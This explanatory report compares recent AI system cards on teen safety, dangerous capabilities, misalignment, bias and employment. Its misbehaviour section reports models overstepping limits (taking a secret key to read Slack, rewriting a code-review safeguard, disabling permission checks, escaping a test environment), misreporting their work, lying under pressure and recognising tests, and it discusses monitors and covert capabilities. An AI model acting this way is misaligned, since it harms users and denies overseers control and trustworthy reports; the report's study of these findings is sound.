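Two different harms involve minors and sexual content. The first is sexual material about minors, which has its own category in the Production Benchmarks. The share of acceptable answers in this category rose from 90.6% to 95.9% in the October 2025 addendum. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2% in August 2026 on a later version of the test. The second harm is showing a teenager sexual material that an adult might be allowed to see, so the right answer depends on the user's age.

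OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. Its models should not engage in romantic roleplay with them, encourage dangerous challenges or present themselves as a replacement for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person. ChatGPT also limits some sensitive content, suggests breaks during long sessions and offers parental controls.

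OpenAI first published tests of these rules in the August 2026 card. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on self-harm, with 98.7% of answers meeting the standard for teenagers, and on sexual content, with 97.1%. It was weaker on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, at 86.5%, and weakest on eating disorders, at 80.8%. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 63.5% on eating disorders, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, which suggests that this test set, too, was small.

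OpenAI built the rules for teenagers into Astra's post-training. It reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities.

OpenAI ran the Astra tests with the under-18 protections already in place, so the scores measure only how the model treats users the system has identified as teenagers. If ChatGPT takes a 15-year-old for an adult, it applies the adult rules. To estimate how well the protections work in practice, a reader would also need to know how often the age prediction is wrong.

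### How Anthropic's tests differ

Anthropic writes artificial prompts for its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm and sorts them by risk. When Claude Opus 4.5 was among its newest models, Anthropic described three groups: prompts that show clear danger, such as a person in crisis asking for methods; harmless prompts, such as questions about research on suicide prevention; and ambiguous prompts, which may involve fiction or an indirect expression of distress. Anthropic runs the tests without the system prompt (the standing instructions in Claude's app) to see how the model behaves by itself.

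Anthropic and OpenAI report on many of the same topics. One of Anthropic's recent cards gives separate results for harmful requests, harmless requests, longer conversations, child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. OpenAI's August card scores eating disorders only for users under 18. OpenAI scores emotional reliance separately, but the Anthropic card has no heading for it among its mental health tests.

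Anthropic's summaries are fairly frank about models getting worse. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic (2026) reported very low over-refusal but "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. The company largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, and said it was working to correct them in the training of future models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on user wellbeing and child safety.

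In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The claude.ai system prompt again improved its behaviour.

Changing the system prompt is a quick remedy because it doesn't require retraining the model, but it protects only the people who use the product that contains that prompt. A company that builds a companionship or tutoring app on the same model writes its own instructions, so its users may get the behaviour that Anthropic had to correct on its own site. The score without the system prompt is therefore more useful to deployers.

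Many other developers publish cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns them into trading cards, lists 28 from nine developers, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, both from September 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.6 from August. Before comparing a safety percentage in one of these cards with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, readers should check whose policy defined a safe answer, how the developer chose the prompts and whether the safeguards were on. If those differ, a gap of a few points is very weak evidence of which chatbot gives safer advice.

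## What do current cards say about dangerous capabilities and misaligned behavior?

OpenAI and Anthropic have safety frameworks that set rules in advance for a few severe harms, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, which a developer can't undo by correcting the model later. Each new system card reports how the latest model performed against those rules. The cards also cover misaligned behavior, in which models exceed their authority, mislead people or cheat on tasks when nobody asked them to.

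### How a safety framework turns a risk into a decision

A safety framework names a domain, such as cyberattack, and defines a capability threshold within it. The developer tests each new model and judges whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework requires stronger safeguards before release, and sometimes before the company's own staff can use the model. OpenAI's framework covers three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do research that produces better AI.

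In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It rates a model Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. Testing either ability directly would be unsafe, so OpenAI identifies the obstacles that would stop most people and tests whether the model could help overcome them. It thinks practical laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices, and it tested GPT-6 Astra in this area with four sets of questions.

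| Test of laboratory skill | Expert benchmark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The benchmark is roughly an 80th-percentile expert's score, except for tacit knowledge, where it is a consensus of experts. Astra beat it on three tests, one only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct. That adjustment is sensible because a jailbreak might extract the correct answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are now too easy to be informative, and it said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. As a precaution, it still treated Astra as High.

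Astra scored below the threshold on all four biology tests for the Critical level. OpenAI found three of those thresholds hard to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In AI self-improvement, Astra scored 78% on a test built from 41 real bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve, below the company's indicative threshold for High. Both conclusions depend heavily on where OpenAI set the thresholds, so how it chose them matters as well as the scores.

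### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, according to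 its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unreported flaws.

The best evidence comes from trials in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of a widely used browser's protections in 29 hours, though the experts then found that the build it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

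Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI had to extrapolate from a browser and an operating system to "many" systems to reach its rating, and Irregular's result gives some reason to doubt it. If the rating is wrong, it errs on the side of caution. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

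### What the rating triggered

A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI planned for two ways Astra might cause serious harm. Criminals might use it to attack important systems, or it might take damaging actions that nobody had authorised. The second can happen inside the company before any customer has access.

OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on August 28. It also encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated the systems that ran it and monitored every internal use involving tools. Staff on call could stop the work. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use.

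For the public release on September 3, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that look risky face stricter rules. OpenAI first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

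What a model will do depends heavily on the user's level of access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under the Daybreak Blue access programme. Defenders need such attacks to find out which flaws are urgent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests, so the programme does not remove all the safeguards.

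The monitor that looks for unauthorised actions runs alongside Astra's work, so Astra can do damage before the monitor interrupts it. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor in one of its older programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. OpenAI also warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

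### One Anthropic model, two releases

In June 2026, Anthropic began releasing its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on some dangerous topics in its place. These safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless questions. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

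Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI does something similar with Daybreak Blue, but Anthropic's two names help readers because each section of the card can specify which configuration a test used.

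Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives verdicts under the company's safety framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy) and a related document written for legal compliance. The table lists them alongside OpenAI's verdicts on Astra, released the same week.

| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Treated as having reached High | Treated as having reached the threshold, called CB-1 |
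| New biological or chemical weapons | Below Critical | Below the threshold, called CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| Cyberattack | Critical | Strongest of any Anthropic model so far; reported apart from the Responsible Scaling Policy tests |
| Automated AI research | Below High | Below the threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not a domain in the framework | Inconclusive |
| Catastrophe from misalignment | Test results, but no rating | Risk "low" |

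A model would cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could replace one of the few specialists whose knowledge a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The company had experts try to plan catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

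In a second, less reassuring exercise, teams of biologists and language-model experts used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of plant disease specialists. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the CB-2 threshold mainly because of the kinds of mistakes it makes. Reviewers found wrong orders of magnitude and figures that were really guesses, and they said the model rarely had new ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors. This supports Anthropic's judgment, because a model can't replace an expert if it needs one to check its work. Anthropic applied the same extra restrictions on sensitive biology research that it had applied to Mythos 5, so the judgment had less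 practical effect than the threshold's importance would suggest.

Anthropic's handling of the manipulation result is harder to defend. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms of the test are fair, but when OpenAI faced a similar problem with its biology tests, it assumed that Astra had the dangerous ability.

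Automated research has caused a sharper dispute. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because the company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. It reached the same verdict on version 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected that verdict, although he accepted the ones on new weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment. He cited an estimate by the research organisation METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

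An estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold of 2 that the verdict may depend on how one measures progress and how long an acceleration must last to count as "sustained". Mowshowitz agreed with the biology verdict but also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. His complaint is reasonable, because without that information outsiders can check Anthropic's scores but not how it got from those scores to its decision.

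### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models together, unlike its system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, describes the situation as of July 15 and includes a model that had no card because Anthropic had not released it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that this model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic had no plans to release it.

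The longest argument in the report concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic has in mind a model that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems, and that can pursue a goal by itself and hide what it is doing. Such a model might take actions that make a later global catastrophe much more likely, whether or not anyone notices at the time. Anthropic argues in eight claims that this is unlikely:

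1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to act against their overseers unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour in general, and that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low.
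5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The argument is that to cause a catastrophe, a model would need a harmful tendency, the skill to act on it unnoticed, and a way past the safeguards. An error in the claim about one of these need not be disastrous if the claims about the other two are correct.

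Claim 3 matters most, because Anthropic is only "somewhat" confident that its safeguards would stop a thoroughly misaligned model. It offers four grounds for the claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models adversarially, a review of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. Individually, two of these grounds support the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining all four.

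That step is sound if the four grounds are largely independent. Four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds would together reduce them to one sixteenth. But if all four tend to miss the same problem, such as models that behave well when they detect signs of a test, the combined evidence might be little better than one piece.

As part of the fifth claim, Anthropic considers a catastrophe from outside use of its models less likely than one from use within the company. This is plausible because a model used inside an AI developer may be able to influence the training and security of its successors.

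Anthropic lists four main limitations, each affecting a central part of the argument. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. They might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first limitation became more pressing in September, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than its earlier models, though it did not consider them strong enough to change the overall rating.

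In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. METR's staff reviewed the argument using only the internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

Anthropic also disclosed in the report that its filters against biological weapons help, first deployed in May 2025, did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this was more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which received most of the press coverage. The gap doesn't establish that any contractor sought or received dangerous help, but for eleven months a very large number of conversations lacked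 a safeguard on which Anthropic's case for low biological risk partly rested.

### How often do models misbehave?

OpenAI tested how Astra behaves when it can't finish a task without breaking a rule. It ran these tests without most of the external safeguards and designed many of the situations to tempt Astra to break the rule, so the rates in the table are far higher than one would expect in ordinary use.

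| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems when a hacking task was very hard or impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

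The improvement is large, and OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. Astra also reported its work more accurately. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had never made. When a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often.

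Some of the remaining failures would still matter a lot to a business. Without instructions on when to ask before acting, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the office tests that checked for them. The instructions lowered that to 4.3%, but made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without them, 4.5% with them).

To get closer to everyday conditions, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with each model and had a monitor grade misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at that level, about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

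In most of the severity 3 examples, Astra exceeded its authority. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to make an emergency change to a product, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code. In both cases Astra was trying to do its job, which fits OpenAI's explanation that most misalignment in coding happens because the model is too eager to finish and reads its instructions too permissively. Milder flags, such as those for overstated success, were much more common and appeared in about 14% of Astra's tasks.

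A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a reason not to rely too much on the zeros. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. In some of these runs, it tried to plant harmful code in other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

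Stating limits explicitly in instructions helps, but people often leave them unstated. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it is unclear whether it would act the same way toward real targets. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a low count of detected misbehaviour is less reassuring for Astra than for the older model.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and found no sign of an independent goal. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had escaped the limits of a test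 environment at an outside partner and read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behavior, but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authority more readily than Opus 5. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a business instructed it to say something false, it was more likely than those models to comply if it judged that the lie would do little harm.

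Similar behaviour had caused problems outside simulations before OpenAI and Anthropic published these two cards. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cybersecurity safeguards reached real computer systems because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models that Anthropic had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

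In a later analysis, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal what they had done. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. The incidents are evidence that the cards work as warnings, because the faults the cards described were real and had consequences. They also weaken the Risk Report's second claim, that known misalignment has low expected harm, because a known fault can stay harmless for months and then do damage when someone misconfigures a network.

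### Do these risks crowd out everyday harms?

Critics often object that this kind of testing draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. The page counts in the Mythos 5.1 card give this objection some support. Anthropic devotes about 49 pages to alignment, 31 to the tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy and 14 to cybersecurity. Another 27 pages cover the model's welfare. Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating share about four pages, and child safety gets two.

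Page counts are a crude measure, since explaining a new experiment on weapons takes more space than reporting a score on a familiar test. Developers can also reply that rare harms deserve attention in proportion to their size, and that they can correct a bad answer about dieting after release but can't reverse a pandemic. The two kinds of harm also overlap more than the objection implies. A model that spends a customer's money without permission or invents a test result causes an everyday problem, and it is also misaligned in the sense the cards measure.

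The objection is more convincing for release decisions. OpenAI delayed Astra because of what it might do to computer systems. A month earlier, it had released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model performed worse in simulated self-harm conversations, a decline that online experiments had not confirmed. OpenAI's safety framework has no capability threshold for self-harm or emotional dependence, so no finding in those areas automatically requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI could add a limit, such as a maximum failure rate in long conversations with users in crisis, without reducing its work on weapons or cyberattack risks.

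## What do cards say about bias, jobs and society?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough count of what developers publish about their models' wider effects. The 2026 revision covers the documents that developers released with 186 models, plus 248 later sources, mostly independent papers and leaderboards. On average, developers reported nothing on two-thirds of the effects examined, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over the years.

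### What 186 releases left out

Reuel and colleagues gathered technical reports, model and system cards, blog posts and press releases between July and October 2025. They treated everything published at a model's launch as a single source, so bias results counted equally whether they appeared in a blog post or a system card. Sixteen volunteers scored the material on seven dimensions. A developer got 0 for reporting nothing, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a result on a named test, and 3 if a reader could also understand how the developer ran the test and what the result meant. For energy use and financial costs, a developer could also earn 1 by naming its hardware and running time, because a reader could use these to make an estimate. When two volunteers scored the same item, they gave the same score 85% of the time.

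The table shows how many of the 186 releases had nothing on each dimension, followed by average scores calculated from the study's quarterly figures. The 2025 column runs to September.

| Dimension | Nothing reported | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
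| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The last row covers the people who label training data and review disturbing material, often for low pay. It does not cover people whose jobs a model might take. Reuel and colleagues left effects on employment and inequality out of the study because those effects depend on how people use a model.

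An average like this can fall because newcomers publish less than established developers, and the 2022 column covers only 17 models. But some developers also reported less than they used to. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Bias scores recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023, but that quarter had only 11 models, so it is too early to tell whether the decline has ended.

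Scores also differ widely between developers. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven dimensions, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI's three models scored zero on all seven. Meta scored 2.75 on environmental costs and Anthropic scored 0, although Anthropic scored 1.22 on bias.

Reuel and colleagues give developers' own reports an average score of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison is harsher on developers than it looks because each release got a 0 for every dimension it skipped, whereas an outside paper was scored only on the dimensions it studied. Among releases that reported anything on bias, the average bias score was about 2.1, so failing to report is a bigger problem than thin reporting. The scores also measure only how fully a developer described a test, not how good the test was.

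### Why developers stopped reporting

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers. One person at a company said bias was not a priority at the time and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. The first interviewee also said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator.

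Sensitive content, the dimension developers reported most consistently, fits this explanation. Interviewees pointed out that companies worry about toxic output damaging their reputation. Sensitive content is also easier to define than bias, which one interviewee thought depended so heavily on context that no proper tests for it existed.

Ten interviews are not a representative sample, and the interviewers were told to show people the charts before asking them to explain the trends. The answers are evidence about motives, but they can't independently confirm the decline. The explanation is convincing for environmental costs, though. Developers reported on them fairly well in 2022, and existing tools can estimate emissions from the hardware and running time, so a lack of methods can't explain the later silence. Privacy and working conditions are different, because developers never reported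 much on either and there are few reliable ways to measure them.

Outside researchers can make up for some of this, since anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes. But only the company knows how many people labelled its data, and estimating emissions requires knowing how much computing was used and where the data centre is. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even disclose a data centre's zip code.

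### What smaller developers warn about

Well-known companies write only a tiny fraction of all model cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,181 cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. Anyone can upload a model there, so most of the cards almost certainly come from individuals and small teams, often people who have adapted a model someone else trained.

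Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks or limitations, and in 52,983 of those the author had left the site's template unfilled. About 2% of all the cards described an actual risk, and many of these used text copied from another card. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the risks, then checked its output by hand and removed duplicates, leaving 2,863 distinct risks.

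Rao and colleagues then compared the cards with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository contains 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database had 869 incidents drawn from news reports. For this comparison, they counted every mention in the cards, including copies.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
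| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The few authors who describe risks stress bias and technical faults, which people can see when they build and test a model. Some of their warnings are usefully specific, such as one about "biases toward anime female characters", but others, such as "makes mistakes", would apply to any model.

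The biggest omission is deliberate misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the recorded incidents, including a case in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The card for one text-to-video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces", which such a fraud requires, but readers would have to infer the danger themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic do much better, devoting a good part of their cards to misuse.

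Small developers almost never mention jobs. In the MIT repository, 18% of the entries concern socioeconomic and environmental harms, including 3% on inequality and worse employment, while each such topic received between 0.1% and 0.3% in the cards. Only 4% of recorded incidents fall into this category, but this is weak support for the developers' priorities because the database draws on news reports of particular events and can easily miss gradual harms, such as a slow fall in translators' pay. Rao and colleagues reasonably treat the researchers' emphasis on these harms as foresight.

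It would be unfair to expect a hobbyist who adapted a model over a weekend to forecast its effect on wages, but the hobbyist could still copy any relevant warnings from the original developer's card.

### How a current card tests for bias

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has about six pages on bias and integrity, covering political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public test of social stereotypes.

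To test whether a model fills gaps with stereotypes, the benchmark gives it a short story and a question that invites a stereotyped answer. For example, a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old might be trying to book a taxi with an app, and the question might be which of them was struggling with the phone. The story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. To detect models that have merely learned to avoid the subject, a second version of the story makes clear that the younger person was struggling, and the model should then say so.

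Testing for political even-handedness requires a different method, because a request for a political essay has no correct answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that pairs requests from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other why the Republican approach is better. A language model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality. A pair fails if, for example, the first answer is three careful paragraphs and the second is one grudging sentence.

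Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on this test, so about 6 in every 100 pairs were lopsided. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* lists the other results: 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A high score doesn't mean each answer is balanced, because a model could pass by writing equally one-sided essays for both sides. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views only 28% of the time.

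The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, which raises a suspicion of favouritism. But it placed two competitors slightly ahead of Anthropic's own models, so any favouritism can't have been strong. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as bias, as a user who wanted the essay would probably think it does.

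OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias on 500 prompts and published the results separately from the model's system card. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the company considers it an open research problem with no agreed industry-wide definition.

Political bias was a sensitive subject for American developers at the time. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". This may help explain why companies were publicising political tests only weeks after one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees spoke of downplaying bias. Such pressure can encourage reporting on one kind of bias and discourage reporting on another, so a reader who finds "bias" in a table of contents needs to check which kind the developer tested.

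### What a bias score can't tell an employer or a bank

An employer might use a chatbot to shortlist job applicants. If 100 women and 100 men apply and the chatbot picks 20 women and 30 men, the women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's. That is well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination.

The employer could not have foreseen the problem from a near-perfect score on the stereotype benchmark, because the model never had to answer a question about women while screening applicants. It may have marked applicants down for career breaks or preferred phrases that men use more often. The outcome also depends on the employer's instructions, who applied and the length of the shortlist. A bank that sorts loan applications with the same model could have a similar problem with postcodes.

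*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against holding a general-purpose model to a fixed target such as the 80% ratio, because developers cannot foresee many of its uses while building it. The paper recommends disclosing a system's context and supply chain, and testing the system with different designs and inputs.

A developer could test a model for name bias in hiring without knowing who its customers will be. It could give the model the same CVs with only the names changed, repeat this with several typical sets of instructions, and publish how much the rankings changed. An employer would still have to test its own system, but it would know in advance whether a name alone can change a ranking and which instructions make the problem worse.

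### Where did the section on jobs go?

OpenAI's GPT-4 card has a separate section on economic effects, but the *GPT-4o System Card*, published in 2024, mentions them only in a parenthesis. It lists "economic impacts" as an example of large-scale change and cites three other works. The same paragraph cites two works on environmental harms.

The rest of that chapter covers subjects that OpenAI could examine before release. GPT-4o could hold spoken conversations, and some early testers talked to it as if they had formed a bond, saying things like "This is our last day together". On American medical licensing questions, GPT-4o scored 89.4%, up from 78.2% for its predecessor. OpenAI also worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and reported that the gap with English had narrowed. These findings are better evidence than the borrowed studies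 in GPT-4's economic section, and the language tests measure a real inequality between users. But this focus meant that discussion of employment, which is much harder to test before release, almost disappeared.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has no main section on jobs, wages or inequality. The closest material is the AI self-improvement test built from bugs in the company's own research. The test measures how well a model does skilled work, but OpenAI uses it to judge whether automated research could become dangerous, not what would happen to the researchers.

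Anthropic says its standard safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 cover its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Employment isn't on that list or in the headings of the Sonnet 5 card's safeguards chapter. Both cards are long and may mention jobs in passing elsewhere, but neither treats the subject as prominently as OpenAI did in 2023.

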